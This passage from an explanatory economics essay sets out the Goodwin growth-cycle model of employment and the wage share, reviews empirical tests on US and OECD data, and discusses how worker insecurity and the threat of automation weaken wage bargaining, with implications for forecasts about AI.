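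At first, employment and the wage share both rise. Profits are high, capital grows 3.3% a year, and firms create jobs faster than the labour force grows. As employment climbs above 95%, wages start to outpace productivity.

Employment peaks when the wage share gets back to 64%. But labour is still scarce, so wages keep growing faster than productivity. The wage share keeps rising and the profit share falls, which is called a profit squeeze. Owners then have less to invest, and new jobs no longer keep up with growth in the labour force.

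Once employment drops below 95%, wages lag behind productivity and the wage share falls. Profits are still too low to pay for enough new capital, so employment also continues to fall.

In the last phase, the wage share is below 64% again and employment recovers. But many people are still looking for work, so wages lag behind productivity until employment reaches 95% and the cycle starts over.

| Turning point | Employment rate | Wage share | Real wage growth | Job growth |
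|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage share lowest | 95.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Employment highest | 96.4% | 64.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Wage share highest | 95.0% | 68.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Employment lowest | 93.6% | 64.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Real wages and the number of jobs grow in every year of this cycle, which is why Goodwin called it a growth cycle. In the bad years, real wages grow more slowly than productivity, and jobs grow more slowly than the labour force. The employment rate peaks about seven years before the wage share does.

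### Predators and prey

Biologists use the same pair of equations to model populations of sharks and fish. The fish multiply if there are no sharks, and the sharks starve if there are no fish. When fish are plentiful, the sharks multiply until too few fish are left to feed them. The shark population then collapses and the fish recover.

Moura and Ribeiro (2013) explain in *Testing the Goodwin growth-cycle macroeconomic dynamics in Brazil* that the employment rate corresponds to the fish and the wage share to the sharks. If wages took no share of output, employment would grow without limit, by 5.3% a year in the example. If nobody had a job, the wage share would shrink towards zero.

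Goodwin thought the likeness went beyond the equations. Theocarakis notes that he found Volterra's problem of two populations that are "partly complementary, partly hostile" helpful for understanding capitalism. Workers and owners compete over output, but workers need the capital that profits pay for, and owners need people to operate it.

The choice of predator is a matter of taste and makes no difference to the mathematics. Moura and Ribeiro describe two other readings, one in which profits prey on employment and another in which the unemployed prey on those with jobs by competing with them for work. They warn against taking any of these readings literally.

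### Why the cycle neither grows nor dies out

The two growth rates look simpler when written as distances from the resting point:

growth of *u* = ρ(*v* − *v*\*)

growth of *v* = (*k*/σ)(*u*\* − *u*)

Neither variable responds to its own distance from its resting value. Only low employment can lower the wage share, but when the share is at 68%, employment is still falling past 95%. By the time the share is back at 64%, its resting value, employment is at its lowest, so the share keeps falling. A frictionless pendulum also swings past its resting point, because it moves fastest there.

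To see that the economy returns to exactly where it started, consider the quantity

*H* = (*k*/σ)(*u* − *u*\* ln *u*) + ρ(*v* − *v*\* ln *v*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. As the economy moves, the first term changes at the rate (*k*/σ)ρ(*u* − *u*\*)(*v* − *v*\*) and the second at minus the same rate, so *H* never changes. It is lowest at the resting point and higher in every direction from there, like the height of the side of a bowl. An economy that starts partway up the bowl has to keep circling at that height.

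The starting point therefore sets the size of the cycle. If a shock pushes the economy onto a wider loop, it stays there until another shock. Nguyen Huu and Costa-Lima (2013), in *Orbits in a stochastic Goodwin-Lotka-Volterra model*, showed that the loops also close for a wide range of curved wage and investment equations. When they added random disturbances to productivity, the economy moved from loop to loop, but they proved that it always completes a turn in finite time.

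Because each cycle is a closed loop, the wage share ends where it began, so its growth rate averages zero over the cycle. The first equation then implies that the employment rate averages exactly *v*\*. By the same reasoning, the wage share averages *u*\*. The resting values are therefore also the long-run averages, even if the economy never comes to rest.

### How long a cycle takes

Near the resting point, *u* and *v* in front of the brackets hardly change, so we can replace them with *u*\* and *v*\*. If *x* is the distance of the wage share from rest and *y* that of the employment rate, then

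ẋ = ρ*u*\**y* and ẏ = −(*k*/σ)*v*\**x*

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives ẍ = −(ρ*u*\**v*\**k*/σ)*x*. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, which completes one oscillation in

2π/√(ρ*u*\**v*\**k*/σ) years

With *k* = 1, the expression under the root is 1 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1/3, or 0.288, and a cycle takes about 12 years. With *k* = 0.25, it is 0.051, and a cycle takes about 28 years. When profits rise or fall, owners who reinvest a quarter of their profits change their investment by a quarter as much, so employment takes longer to turn around. Wide loops take somewhat longer than narrow ones.

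### Stronger bargaining changes employment, not the average wage share

The two bargaining parameters, γ and ρ, appear in the formula for average employment but not in the formula for the average wage share.

If unions become stronger and wages grow two percentage points faster at every employment rate, γ falls from 0.93 to 0.91. Average employment then drops from 95% to 93%, and the average wage share stays at 64%.

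Workers do gain for a while. If the economy was at rest when the unions became stronger, the wage share climbs to about 70% over seven years and stays above 64% for another seven. By then low investment has reduced employment to 91%, and the wage share then falls as low as 58%. Someone who worked only during the first half of this cycle would reasonably conclude that stronger unions had raised the wage share.

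In the long run, the wage share has to leave enough profit to equip a growing labour force with increasing capital per worker. Once σ, *k*, α and β are given, only one profit share does that. If workers get more than the remainder, too few jobs are created, and unemployment weakens their bargaining power until the wage share falls. Theocarakis quotes the harsh political lesson Goodwin drew, "the fatuity and pusillanimity of social democracy".

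The result also clears up a puzzle in Marx, who insisted that capital accumulation determines wages and never the reverse, yet described cycles in which high wages slow accumulation. Mohun and Veneziani suggest that the two claims apply to different timescales. Wages affect investment within a cycle, but technology and investment determine what workers receive over many cycles.

This makes the average wage share a poor gauge of bargaining power. In the example, the economies with strong and weak unions have the same average share, even though workers in the strong unions can demand two points more wage growth at any given level of employment. It also complicates the argument of Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, who attribute the fall in the US wage share to weaker workers. In the model, weaker workers should mean lower unemployment, as they argue, but no lasting fall in the share unless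 something else changed too. For example, owners may have begun to reinvest a smaller part of their profits.

How reliable the result is depends on two conditions. The first is that bargaining does not change σ, *k* or α. A union that got owners to invest more of their profits would raise the average wage share, and one whose demands led firms to buy labour-saving machines might lower it.

The second condition is that wages respond to employment. In *United We Stand*, Caputo Bugallo, Kejsefman and Castro (2026) replaced that assumption with a simulation of wage bargaining. Their simulated economy has one firm, one union and 900 workers on a square grid. In each period, every employed worker judges their own strength by how many people nearby have jobs and how that number has changed. The union averages these judgments to set the next wage. The firm invests all its profits, as in Goodwin's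 original model.

Wage growth then rose with employment almost in a straight line, much as Goodwin had assumed. When workers gave more weight to recent changes, the line became a loop, and the same unemployment rate led to smaller raises if employment had just been falling. Without a union, wages never changed, and the wage share fell towards zero as productivity grew. Most of the simulated economies without a union still ended up near full employment.

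So a change in workers' strength may not change the average wage share, but a complete loss of bargaining does. High employment doesn't protect the share if workers can't use it to get higher pay. The simulation is weaker evidence for the wage equation. Its rules make workers feel stronger when their neighbours have jobs, and since the firm hires at random, the average neighbourhood looks much like the whole economy. The slope of the line in the main example, 0.40, is just the product of two settings, 0.5 and 0.8. Equating having no union with frozen wages is also extreme, because workers without a union can still quit for a better offer.

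### What the model leaves out

#### Demand

Firms in the model sell everything they produce, so lower wages always mean more investment. In practice, when workers have less to spend, firms may be left with unsold goods and idle machines, and so have little reason to buy new ones. Dávila-Fernández (2017) added how much of their capacity firms use as a third variable, alongside employment and the profit share.

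Even a weak effect of wages on demand can change the cycle. *An Analysis of Pseudo-Goodwin Cycles in a Wage-Led Minsky Model* (Buchner, 2025) studies this in a related model in which debt drives the cycles and the wage share merely follows. The closed loop becomes a spiral that grows without limit if higher wages slightly increase output, and one that shrinks to the economy's resting point if they slightly reduce it.

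#### Debt

In the Goodwin model, owners invest only what they have earned, so nobody borrows. Albarrán-García, Alvarez-Ramírez and García-Azpeitia (2026), in *Endogenous Cycles in a Keen-Goodwin Model with Minsky Debt*, analysed a version in which firms borrow whenever they want to invest more than their profits. At an interest rate of zero, debt has no effect on wages or jobs, and the Goodwin loops remain. At a small positive rate, interest payments reduce profits, and the resting point attracts or repels the economy depending on how much firms owe and how strongly their investment responds to profits. Instead of infinitely many possible loops, there can be a single cycle whose size does not depend on where the economy started. Under some conditions, the economy can also move towards a state in which wages and employment vanish while debt grows without limit relative to output.

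#### Government

The model has no taxes, unemployment benefits or public jobs. Some of these would fit into the existing equations. More generous benefits, for example, improve workers' outside option, which raises wage growth at every employment rate, as stronger unions do above. Public investment would be harder to include, because it adds capital without requiring private profits. Grasselli and Maheshwari list several papers that add government policy to the model, including some on the delays before it takes effect.

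#### A ceiling on employment

The equations allow the employment rate to exceed 100%, which is impossible. In the example with *k* = 0.25, employment stays below 100% as long as the cycle is small. But if the wage share starts below about 51% while employment is at 95%, employment later passes 100%. With *k* = 1, starting about eight points below the resting share is enough for this to happen.

Nguyen Huu and Costa-Lima avoid this with a wage curve that steepens as employment approaches 100%. For example, wage growth of 0.0025/(1 − *v*) − 0.03 matches the straight line near 95% employment, but reaches 22% a year at 99%, where the straight line gives 6%. Wages then rise so fast that profits disappear before everyone is employed. Caputo Bugallo and colleagues instead let the firm hire until everyone is employed. Their model economy stays at full employment for long stretches, with wages growing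 faster than productivity, until falling profits end the boom.

#### Substitution between capital and labour

At any moment, each unit of capital needs a fixed number of workers, as in a bakery where every oven needs a baker, so the elasticity of substitution is zero. Capital per worker increases over time, by 2% a year in the example, but wages do not affect the rate. Marx's farmers bought machinery as soon as wages rose by a shilling, but in this model they could not have raised capital per worker any faster than 2% a year.

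If firms can replace workers with machines when wages rise, employment falls at once, before lower profits have slowed investment. As a result, the cycles tend to die out. In the 1980s, the economist Frederick van der Ploeg extended the model to allow such substitution, along with saving by households. But even in his version, firms need some people to work with the machines, and the wage share stays above zero only if they do.

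## Testing the Goodwin model against data

Economists who say that data support the Goodwin model may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that employment and the wage share move in the loop the model predicts, with employment rising first and the wage share following. Economists call this loop the Goodwin pattern, whatever its cause. A stronger claim is that the model's formulas correctly predict a country's average employment rate and wage share from its growth and investment. The strongest is that conflict over wages causes the loop, because scarce labour raises the wage share and a high wage share then reduces employment.

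### Does the loop appear?

In the United States, employment typically peaks before the wage share, as Goodwin's model predicts. Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2021), in *The distributive cycle*, separated quarterly data series from 1949 to early 2020 into waves of different lengths. The employment rate, the output gap (output relative to an estimate of the economy's potential) and six measures of the wage share all had a strong wave of about ten years. In waves lasting 4 to 16 years, employment and output typically peaked about a quarter of a cycle before the wage share, or two and a half years in a ten-year cycle. Goodwin's equations produce the same quarter-cycle lead, which came to seven years in the 28-year example.

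According to Tarassow's *The empirical relevance of Goodwin's business cycle model for the US economy* (2010), Mohun and Veneziani found that American loops all ran in the expected direction but differed in position, size and length. Mark Setterfield and others have noted that the loop has been hard to see in unfiltered US data since about 2000.

The United States may also have had a slower cycle. *Longer-run distributive cycles* (Barrales-Ruiz and von Arnim, 2017) found a roughly 30-year cycle in the period before 1980. But its data start in 1948, so that period covers only one such cycle, which may simply reflect the postwar boom and its end.

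Evidence from other countries is weaker. Grasselli and Maheshwari mention a 2010 study of 67 countries by Garcia-Molina and Medina, in which some countries showed Goodwin's loop, some showed a loop in the opposite direction and some showed none. In *Cyclical patterns of employment, wage inequality and the functional distribution of income*, Skott and Aboobaker (2025) think we should expect this, because foreign demand and prices can strongly affect a small trading economy, and a large public sector does not hire and fire according to profits. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a missing loop is rarely evidence against the model.

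### Filters and measures of activity

If the wage share drifts downwards for decades, its loops slide down the chart and overlap. This is one reason the raw data for the ten countries Grasselli and Maheshwari studied look nothing like closed loops. Most researchers therefore remove the trend first. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, for example, fits a smooth line through a series and subtracts it.

The American results hold under several such filters. Tarassow used raw data and two kinds of filtered data for 1948–2006 and concluded that the labour market drives the wage share and that a high wage share holds back the economy.

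But the results depend on where a researcher draws the line between trend and cycle. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Mućk and co-authors that counted waves of up to 8 years as short-run and waves of 8 to 50 years as medium-run. The wage share fell when output rose in the short-run waves, but rose with output in the medium-run waves. Both findings fit a wage share that falls at the start of a boom and rises later, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about how booms affect workers. The strong ten-year wave is also close to the 8-year boundary, so a small change in the cut-off moves it from one group to the other.

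The results depend even more on how economic activity is measured. Charpe, Bridji and McAdam used the growth of output instead of its level, in more than a century of data for Britain, France and the United States. In their American data from 1898 to 2010, the wage share leads growth in cycles of almost every length, whereas economic activity usually leads the wage share. According to Stamegna's *Induced innovation, the distributive cycle, and the changing pattern of labour productivity*, they found that a high wage share reduces growth over short periods but precedes faster growth in the long run.

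The reversed order is weaker evidence against the Goodwin model than it seems. In the model, output grows at the rate *k*(1 − *u*)/σ, so growth is highest when the wage share is lowest, and the two are half a cycle apart. A series half a cycle ahead of another is also half a cycle behind it, so neither leads, and a small disturbance can make either one appear to lead. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues report that the level of output does lead the wage share in postwar US data.

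The positive relation over long periods is a more serious challenge, because nothing in Goodwin's equations produces it. But it rests on few observations. A 113-year period contains only three or four 30-year waves, and this one includes two world wars.

### Do the formulas return the right averages?

To test the formulas, a researcher estimates a country's productivity growth, labour force growth, capital–output ratio and wage equation, uses these estimates to calculate the resting point, and compares the results with the country's actual averages. David Harvie did this in 2000 with data from 1959 to 1994 for ten members of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The model seemed to fail badly. Its employment rates were off by 9% on average and its wage shares by 38%, and its cycles lasted only one to two years. Harvie concluded that the model was "inadequate at the quantitative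 level".

Much of the failure came from Harvie entering percentages as plain numbers, an error that Grasselli and Maheshwari discovered. It made the coefficients of the wage equation 100 times too large. In the previous section's example, with γ = 0.93, ρ = 1 and productivity growth of 0.02, the resting employment rate is (0.02 + 0.93)/1, or 95%. If γ and ρ are 100 times larger, it is (0.02 + 93)/100, or 93.0%, because productivity growth then has almost no effect. The cycle also becomes ten times shorter, since its length depends on the square root of ρ. For Britain, the correction raised the predicted employment rate from 85% to 96%. The corrected cycle lengths are 10 to 22 years.

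The errors in the wage share had other causes. Harvie treated all self-employed income as profit, even though the self-employed made up more than 15% of workers in most of the ten countries early in the period. The original model also assumes that owners reinvest all their profits. Grasselli and Maheshwari counted the average employee's pay as wages for each self-employed worker and estimated the share of profits reinvested, *k*, for each country. They also extended the data to 2010 and replaced Greece with Denmark. The average error then fell to 0.53% for employment and 2.54% for the wage share.

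These small errors are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method makes them likely. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, profits are 360 billion dollars and owners reinvest 90 billion. A researcher who divides 90 by 360 gets *k* = 0.25, and the formula then returns a wage share of 64%. But the researcher calculated *k* from profits of 360 billion, which already imply that share. With *k* calculated this way, the formula returns the right answer whenever capital grows about as fast as output.

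Likewise, the predicted employment rate differs from the actual average only if wages and productivity grew at different rates, because a fitted straight line passes through the average of the data. If wages grew 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity and ρ is 0.5, the prediction is 0.6 points too high. The close fit therefore confirms that wages roughly kept up with productivity and that capital roughly kept up with output, which many other growth models also predict.

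The slope of the wage equation is more informative. In Grasselli and Maheshwari's estimates, each extra percentage point of employment went with 0.11 points more real wage growth in Canada and 0.75 points more in Germany, with most other countries in between. The relation was statistically clear everywhere except in Canada and held fairly steady over five decades. This supports the part of the model based on Marx's idea of a reserve army.

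Grasselli and Maheshwari also tried to match the model to the whole path of each economy. They started it from every observed point and kept the start that fitted best. Measured as a share of each country's average, the typical error was between 1.4% (the United States) and 4.5% (Finland) for employment, and between 2.3% (Germany) and 9.3% (Norway) for the wage share. Employment rates vary so little that 4.5% is a large error. It is about the size of the typical swing in Finnish employment, so a flat line at the average might have fitted nearly as well. The model also missed the decline in the wage share in most countries, most notably in the United States. It cannot produce a lasting decline, because its wage share always returns to where it started.

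#### Adding company debt

*Empirical analysis of a debt-augmented Goodwin model for the United States*, by Bailly, Mortier and Giraud, fitted the Goodwin–Keen model to data on American non-financial firms from 1959 to 2019. In this version of the Goodwin model, firms can borrow to invest more than their profits. American firms as a group never invested more than their profits in that period, so the model implied that their debt should have shrunk, but it grew. The paper solved this by letting firms in the model pay dividends.

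This version of the model tracks the rise in debt and produces employment cycles of about 27 years, but it fits the wage share less well. Under the model, the fall in employment in the early 1980s should have lowered the wage share by the end of the decade. In the data used to test it, the share stayed about level through the 1980s and 1990s.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the capital–output ratio runs from 2 to 6, the entire range that Bailly and colleagues allowed. Six decades of data cover little more than two 27-year cycles, too few to estimate much precisely. When Bailly and colleagues ran the model forward for a century, fewer than 1% of the simulations ended in a corporate debt crisis, but they caution that a model without banks or a government could not have captured the crisis of 2007–2009.

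Goodwin's equations may still be useful for short-term forecasts. Bailly and colleagues cite a 2021 study by McIsaac in which a version of them with random shocks forecast the American economy up to two years ahead better than a standard statistical model did.

### Does conflict over wages cause the loop?

Goodwin's explanation has two halves: a profit squeeze when jobs are plentiful, and a loss of jobs when the wage share is high. Economists usually test both with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each variable from recent values of all of them. Leaving out constants, the simplest version is

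employment now = *a* × employment last quarter + *b* × wage share last quarter + surprise

wage share now = *c* × wage share last quarter + *d* × employment last quarter + surprise

Goodwin's mechanism requires a negative *b* and a positive *d*. In practice, researchers include several past quarters, then add a surprise to one equation and trace how both variables respond over the following years.

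Surprises often affect both equations in the same quarter. Suppose the bakery has value added of 75,000 dollars a quarter and pays its staff 45,000, a wage share of 60%. A street festival raises value added to 82,500, and the same five employees handle the extra customers for the same pay. The wage share drops to 54.5%. An economist who assumes that output cannot affect the wage share within a quarter will conclude that the lower wage share raised output, even though the festival caused both changes.

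Most studies that support the Goodwin model make that assumption. Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues defend it by arguing that wages catch up with a boom only slowly. When they apply it, a rise in output or employment lifts the wage share for years, and a rise in the wage share lowers output for about a year and employment for about a year and a half. When they make the opposite assumption, the profit squeeze still appears after a brief dip in the wage share, but the effect of the wage share on output disappears and its effect on employment becomes marginal.

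*Evidence on Goodwin cycles across US golden age and neoliberal era* (Barrales-Ruiz, Rada and von Arnim, 2024) repeated the exercise with a different filter and with output, employment and the wage share in one system. It found strong evidence for both halves of the model over the postwar period as a whole, but both weakened over time. *Changing dynamics and tail risks of aggregate demand and income distribution* (Barrales-Ruiz and Mendieta-Muñoz, 2024) also found weaker effects in the more recent period, in both booms and slumps.

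#### Productivity swings

The economist Marc Lavoie objects that the wage share can fall in a recovery without any change in pay, because firms keep managers, guards and trained staff through a slump and output per worker rises when business picks up. Michael Cauvel tested this on US data for 1947–2016 by splitting the wage share into real pay and output per worker. Goodwin's mechanism appeared under the usual assumption that output does not affect productivity within the same quarter. When Cauvel dropped that assumption, the evidence for the mechanism disappeared.

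Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues defend the Goodwin model, objecting that Cauvel's alternative fails standard statistical checks. In *Pseudo, or not?*, von Arnim and Eick (2025) also defend it, citing theoretical work showing that productivity swings alone cannot generate the loop. They add that American productivity has hardly moved with the business cycle since the 1980s, while the loop has continued.

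Stamegna splits the wage share in the same way for 1948–2019 and still finds both halves of the mechanism when output can affect productivity immediately. However, output responds more to changes in productivity than to changes in pay. A new machine and a pay cut both lower the wage share, but only the pay cut means workers have lost ground in a conflict over wages. Cauvel's objection therefore weakens the claim that wages drive the loop, though it may not explain the loop away.

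#### Debt

Engelbert Stockhammer and Jo Michell proposed a different cause in *Pseudo-Goodwin cycles in a Minsky model*. Their starting point is the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that good times encourage firms to borrow too much. In the simple version that Buchner writes out, output *y*, firms' debt relative to income *f* and the wage share *w* follow

ẏ = *y*(1 − *f*)

ḟ = *f*(*py* − 1)

ẇ = *w*(*ry* − *c* − *w*)

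where *p*, *r* and *c* are positive constants. Output grows as long as debt is low. High output leads to more borrowing, debt builds up until output shrinks, and firms then pay the debt down until output can recover. The wage share keeps moving towards *ry* − *c*, a level that depends on output, so it rises and falls a little later than output does. On a chart of output and the wage share, this looks just like Goodwin's loop. But *w* does not appear in the first two equations, so a government that doubled or halved the wage share would not change the path of output at all.

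Von Arnim and Eick confirmed that this can happen in a more detailed model. They replaced debt with the stock market's valuation of firms relative to the cost of their capital, and the loop appeared whether a higher wage share reduced output, left it unchanged or slightly raised it. Still, they regarded the debt explanation as a theoretical possibility with no support in data. The only direct test they knew of was by Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues, who had added the same stock market ratio to their vector autoregression and still found that a high wage share reduced output. Von Arnim and Eick argued that, if the rival explanation were true, researchers should be able to find that higher wages raise output. But the explanation doesn't require this, because the wage share has no effect on output in the equations above.

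A year later, Cauvel and Kim (2026) found more direct evidence in *Goodwin and Household Credit-Driven Cycles*, which looked at household debt instead of company debt. They predicted US output and the US wage share separately, each from ten years of past household debt and from measures of government policy. Between 1963 and 2000, the two predicted series traced the same kind of loop as the real ones. A vector autoregression on the predictions also showed both halves of Goodwin's mechanism, even though neither variable was used to predict the other. These results cannot settle the cause, because forty quarters of past debt can fit many different patterns, and Cauvel and Kim expect that any one of the three variables could reproduce the relation between the other two.

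They therefore put output, the wage share and household debt into one system. More household debt raised output at first and lowered it some years later. The profit squeeze remained, but the effect of the wage share on output was no longer statistically clear, even with the assumption that usually favours Goodwin. In a panel of 30 economies, debt again led to a boom and then a decline, and the wage share had no clear effect on output.

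| Test on US data | What can happen within one period | Higher wage share → output | Higher output → wage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrales-Ruiz and colleagues, two variables | Wage share affects output | Falls for about a year | Rises |
| Same | Output affects wage share | No clear effect | Dips, then rises |
| Same, with stock market valuation | Wage share affects output | Falls | Rises |
| Cauvel and Kim, with household debt | Wage share affects output | No clear effect | Rises |
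| Same | Each affects the other | Rises | Dips, then rises |

Cauvel and Kim's results are fragile too. When they leave out government policy, the negative effect of the wage share on output returns, though that version has statistical problems. Their longest model estimates about 30 coefficients per equation from fewer than 60 years of data. Still, every test in the table finds a profit squeeze, while the effect of the wage share on output depends on what the researcher assumes and includes.

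The profit squeeze may not always involve bargaining either. Skott and Aboobaker simulate an economy in which the real wage never changes. Firms adjust their staff slowly, so output per worker and the wage share both vary over the business cycle. The simulation still produces a loop between employment and the wage share like the American one, so the loop alone is poor evidence that workers gain and lose power over the cycle. The slopes of the wage equations are better evidence, because they show that pay itself grows faster when jobs are plentiful.

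### From short cycles to long trends

Skott and Aboobaker warn against extrapolating cyclical patterns to long-term trends and against believing that policies to boost demand are the key to greater equality. They find that the wage gap between American graduates and other workers narrows when employment is high, yet it widened over several decades that included long booms. The loop in the wage share likewise appeared both in the postwar decades, when inequality was falling, and after the 1970s, when it rose, so the mechanism behind it cannot by itself explain why the two periods differed.

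The relation between wages and growth may change direction over time. Barrales-Ruiz, Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Growth is wage-led in the long run* that a higher wage share goes with faster growth over long periods, although several of the same economists find that it reduces output within a cycle. One possible reason is that expensive labour encourages firms to invent and buy labour-saving technology, which raises productivity. Stamegna finds some support for this, since a rise in pay is followed by a lasting rise in productivity. But American growth and the American wage share both declined over the same decades, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

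The first lesson for forecasts about AI is that a cycle can hide or exaggerate the trend for several years. If the wage share falls by 2.3 points a decade, as it did on average between 1996 and 2022, and also swings one point above and below this trend in a ten-year cycle, it rises by about 0.9 points in the five years of the upswing and falls by about 3.2 points in the next five. Extrapolating from the upswing would give a gain of 1.7 points a decade, while extrapolating from the downswing would give a loss of 6.3 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' series has fallen at a pace similar to the downswing's, 6.6 points a decade, since early 2024. An ordinary cycle on top of the old trend could look like a dramatic effect of AI. A boom in AI investment could also tighten the labour market and raise the wage share for a few years while AI was lowering the trend.

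The second lesson is that the wage share may not recover if AI lowers it. Goodwin's model seems to imply a recovery, because higher profits pay for new jobs until workers can again demand more. But this depends on the effect of the wage share on output, which is the less certain half of the mechanism. Some tests do not find that effect, including Cauvel and Kim's main test with household debt. The recovery is also uncertain because all the data come from economies in which new machines needed people to operate them.

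## How insecurity and the threat of automation weaken bargaining

Between 2010 and 2019 the US employment rate rose by six percentage points, and unemployment fell below 4%. By Marx's and Goodwin's reasoning, workers should have used this scarcity of labor to win a larger share of output. But the wage share hardly moved, as Setterfield (2021) points out in *Whatever happened to the 'Goodwin pattern'?* In the previous boom, employment recovered strongly after 2003, yet the wage share fell until 2006.

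Pay kept up with output per worker in the upswing of 2009–2019, but output per worker was growing slowly. Real wages rose 0.8% a year, compared with 2.4% in the boom of the 1960s. Some of that difference comes from weaker productivity growth rather than bargaining, but this doesn't explain why workers failed to win raises above productivity growth when labour was scarce.

### Was labour really scarce?

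The official unemployment rate may have made the labour market look tighter than it was. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and part-time workers who want full-time jobs. A broader rate that includes both groups was still about 7% at the peak of the boom.

The average spell of unemployment also lengthened, from 9.2 weeks between 1948 and 1973 to 16.3 weeks between 1990 and 2019. For a worker who earns 1,000 dollars a week and would get 400 in benefits, losing the job costs about 5,500 dollars if the search for a new one lasts 9.2 weeks and about 9,800 if it lasts 16.3, even if the unemployment rate is the same in both cases. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, use this cost of job loss to measure bargaining power. They argue that globalisation, new technology and market concentration lowered the wage share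 mainly by raising this cost.

Hidden slack may therefore help explain why the wage share was low, but it does not explain well why the share stayed flat, because slack shrank by every measure during the recovery. Setterfield concludes that something else had broken the link between jobs and pay.

### Fear in place of unemployment

Setterfield's answer is worker insecurity, a fear of losing one's job or income that persists even when unemployment is low. Union membership fell from a peak of about 35% of American workers after the war to 10% in 2019, and 6% in private firms. More jobs became temporary or part-time. Firms began to cut staff in good years as well as bad, and they could credibly threaten to move production, first to the southern states and later abroad. Setterfield calls the result an "incomes policy based on fear", a phrase he takes from the economist John Cornwall. Incomes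 policies hold down wage and price rises, usually through agreements between unions, employers and the state.

His index of worker insecurity, which combines measures of these changes, rose steeply from the 1970s to the 1990s:

| US average | 1974–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker insecurity index | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment | 6.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Inflation | 9.6% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
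| Wage share (not the Bureau's measure) | 59.1% | 58.4% | 57.7% |

In the 1990s unemployment and inflation were both low, yet the wage share drifted down. Setterfield argues that fear of losing their jobs now kept workers from pushing for higher wages, as high unemployment had before, so the Federal Reserve no longer had to raise unemployment to keep prices stable. Alan Greenspan, its chair at the time, told Congress that workers' fear was one reason to worry less about inflation.

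Setterfield's model of this is a tug-of-war. Workers aim for a wage share *u*<sub>W</sub> and push up wages faster the further they are from it. Firms aim for a lower wage share, *u*<sub>F</sub>, and push up prices in the same way:

wage growth = μ(*u*<sub>W</sub> − *u*)

price growth = φ(*u* − *u*<sub>F</sub>)

Here μ is the power of workers (earlier it stood for the markup) and φ that of firms. Ignoring productivity growth, the wage share settles where wages and prices grow equally fast:

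*u* = (μ*u*<sub>W</sub> + φ*u*<sub>F</sub>)/(μ + φ)

Suppose workers aim for a wage share of 70%, firms aim for 50%, and μ and φ are both 0.2. The share is then 60%, with wages and prices both growing 2% a year. If μ halves, wages grow only 1% a year while prices still grow 2%, so the share falls. It stops at about 57%, where both grow 1.3%. If workers have no power, the share falls to the firms' target of 50%.

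In the model, μ rises with employment and falls with insecurity. A government can therefore let employment rise without raising the wage share if workers become more insecure at the same time. Setterfield thinks μ was close to zero by the 2010s except when almost everyone had a job.

In Goodwin's model, when workers' bargaining power weakens, firms invest and hire more until the average wage share returns to its earlier level. Setterfield's equation takes employment as given, so the same weakening causes a lasting fall in the wage share. The United States after 2000 had more jobs and a lower wage share, which looks more like Setterfield's result.

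Polanco (2026), in *Growth, Distribution, and Working Class Power*, offers a way to combine the two. He distinguishes structural power, which workers have when labour is scarce or costly to replace, from associational power, which comes from organisation. Associational power can change ρ, the extra wage growth that each point of employment brings in Goodwin's equation. When ρ is near zero, a boom no longer raises the wage share. Polanco's preliminary results for Chile suggest that the structure of unions, including their fragmentation, matters more than the size of their membership.

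But the evidence for Setterfield's explanation is thin. The index has only three values, and the last is from a decade before the puzzle it is supposed to explain. It is also built largely from the suspected causes, such as falling union membership, so it can't show that they made workers afraid. Some economists also deny that the link between jobs and pay has broken. The studies in the previous section that remove the long-term trend still find a profit squeeze, though a weaker one in recent decades.

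*Bargaining shocks and the macroeconomy* finds that recent changes in bargaining power have favoured workers. Without these changes, the recent fall in the US wage share would have been 20% larger. The paper attributes most of the fall to shifts in demand.

### How the option to automate lowers wages

Employers can threaten to automate jobs, much as they can threaten to move production abroad. Suppose a job yields 100 dollars a day. The worker could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm gets nothing if the job stays empty. Together they gain 60 by agreeing. If they split this equally, the worker earns a wage of 70 (40 plus 30) and the firm keeps 30.

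Now a machine comes on the market that would earn the firm 30 a day after all its costs. The firm won't accept less than that from employing a worker, so an agreement gives the firm and the worker only 30 more in total than they would have without it. The wage falls to 40 plus half of that 30, or 55. The firm's profit rises to 45, which is more than the machine would earn, so it keeps the worker and doesn't buy the machine.

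In general,

wage = worker's outside option + *b* × (output − worker's outside option − firm's outside option)

where *b* is the part of the gain that goes to the worker. With an equal split, each extra dollar that the machine would earn takes 50 cents off the wage. As with the baker's machine in the first section, the worker loses the job only after the wage has fallen to the outside option, here once the machine would earn more than 60.

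The threat has to be credible. If the firm has only a one-in-three chance of getting the machine to work, its outside option is worth 10 and the wage is 65. Some evidence suggests that employers act on such threats. Fortune (2026) describes a study of American manufacturing that links minimum wage increases to robot adoption. The study did not measure whether the displaced workers found other jobs.

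### What Leduc and Liu's model explains

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) adds the option to automate to a standard model of how firms and job seekers find each other. Every quarter, each firm with an unfilled position draws a random cost of automating it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine. Otherwise it advertises the job, and if the job stays unfilled, it can consider automation again the next quarter. This option gives an unfilled position value, and the firm can hold out for at least that much when it negotiates with a job seeker.

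Leduc and Liu took some of the model's numbers from earlier research and official statistics. In the model, workers and firms split the gain equally, 10% of jobs end each quarter, and unemployment averages just under 6%. A machine produces as much as a worker, but running it costs 98% of the value of its output, so it is barely profitable. They then used American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018 to estimate the cost of creating and automating positions and the random shocks that hit the economy.

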